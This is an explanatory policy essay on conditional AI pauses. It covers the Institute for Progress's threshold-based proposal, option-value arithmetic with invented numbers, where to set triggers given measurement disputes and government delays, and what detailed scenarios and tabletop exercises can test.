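In a year or two, people will know more about some of the points they disagree on, such as whether AI greatly speeds up its own development. A government can prepare for a pause now and start it only if a danger specified in advance appears. The benefit of keeping that choice open is called option value.

Suppose, in an invented example, that AI progress might suddenly accelerate. If it did, a government that already had inspectors, legal powers and secure data centers could cut the risk by 15 percentage points, while one that had to improvise could cut it by only 5. If preparing has a downside of 0.1 units, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of such an acceleration is above 1 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 80 percent could both support preparing, even though they would disagree about pausing today. If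 the new powers also carried an expected harm of 0.5 units, because a later government might abuse them, the break-even chance would rise to 6 percent.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, bases its proposal on this kind of "if-then" reasoning. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. When a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defenses. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster than it does today, but it wants to avoid daily jumps like the one Anthropic's Mythos model made in hacking ability.

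Until then, IFP would take only steps that target serious and irreversible harms, hardly slow the spread of existing AI, are worth having even if the danger never comes, do not penalize more cautious companies and countries, and do not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Its 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing center, a data center whose activity outsiders can fully verify, and joint work with China on ways to check compliance with an agreement. IFP also warns that an unprepared government might respond to a frightening incident with a crude measure such as a ban on new data centers.

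CNAS (2025), a security think tank, also recommends contingency plans for AI emergencies so that the government can act faster. Policymakers discussed "no-regrets" preparations and possible warning signs at a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

A conditional pause also gives researchers stronger models to study by the time it starts, and it doesn't require companies to give up anything today. Skeptics lose little by agreeing to a threshold they expect nobody to reach, which is why IFP thinks concrete thresholds could produce compromises. But an unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder for companies to game.

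### Where to set the trigger

Much of the option value depends on whether the trigger goes off at the right time. In the earlier example with two equally likely worlds, a pause lowers the risk in the alarming world from 35 to 30.8 percent and raises it in the calm one from 5 to 5.8 percent. If each pause also has 0.4 units of other costs, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Risk plus other costs (units) |
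|---|---|
| Never pause | 20.0 |
| Always pause | 18.7 |
| Pause only in the alarming world | 18.1 |
| Trigger that catches 80% of alarming worlds and goes off in 20% of calm ones | 18.6 |
| Trigger that catches 60% of alarming worlds and goes off in 20% of calm ones | 19.0 |

A perfect trigger is worth 0.6 units more than pausing in every case. The 80 percent trigger loses almost all of that advantage, and the 60 percent trigger is worse than always pausing. In this example, a missed alarm adds 4.2 points of risk and a false alarm adds only 0.8, so the government should set the trigger low and accept more false alarms. Someone who thought unnecessary pauses did more damage would set it higher, so the parties still have to argue about the values and probabilities they hoped to avoid.

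They also have to decide what to measure. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests show its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup in its independent measurements as of August 2026. A rule to pause when AI progress accelerates would therefore have taken effect under one set of measurements but not the other.

The trigger also has to allow for government delays. IFP reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. If a government needs a year to get from an alarm to an enforced pause, AI will handle tasks more than three times as long by then, so the trigger has to be below a third of the dangerous task length. If the doubling time is four months, the trigger has to be an eighth of that length. A lower trigger goes off on weaker evidence of danger, so it will be harder to win over people who agreed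 to it because they expected nothing to happen.

Governments also have not agreed on how much risk is too much. Cold War analysts established accepted limits for nuclear systems, but *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) finds no such agreement for AI and warns that AI developers may fill the gap with weaker limits of their own. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) notes that there are no clear thresholds even for when an incident should lead to an emergency response.

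A written trigger also works only if people follow it when its threshold is reached. A company close to the threshold has reason to keep its test results just below it, and a government that fears losing its lead has reason to raise the threshold. Automatic rules would make both harder, but they would also impose a pause when a measurement error set them off.

### What a detailed scenario can test

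A plan that looks good in a table of risks can still fail because nobody has worked out who would carry it out. Detailed scenarios can help people find such gaps. For example, readers of AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, can go through its steps and ask who counts the chips, what inspectors may see, and what happens if one side refuses them entry.

RAND tests responses with live exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes *Day After AGI*, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through a security crisis that is also a sign of transformative AI. Such an exercise could show whether officials would recognize a trigger, have the legal power to act on it, and agree in time. However, participants know it is an exercise, and they may be braver or more cooperative than they would be with real money at stake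 and a real rival.

A scenario doesn't show how likely its events are. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to believe, but every added step must also succeed. If a plan for a matched pause has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, the whole plan has about an 11 percent chance. To reach the 43 percent that the invented example requires, each step would need a chance of about 92 percent. Real steps are related. If China admits inspectors, for example, it is also more likely to declare its chips, so the true figure could be much higher than 11 percent. Negotiators can still use the scenario to find the step most likely to fail and work on it first.
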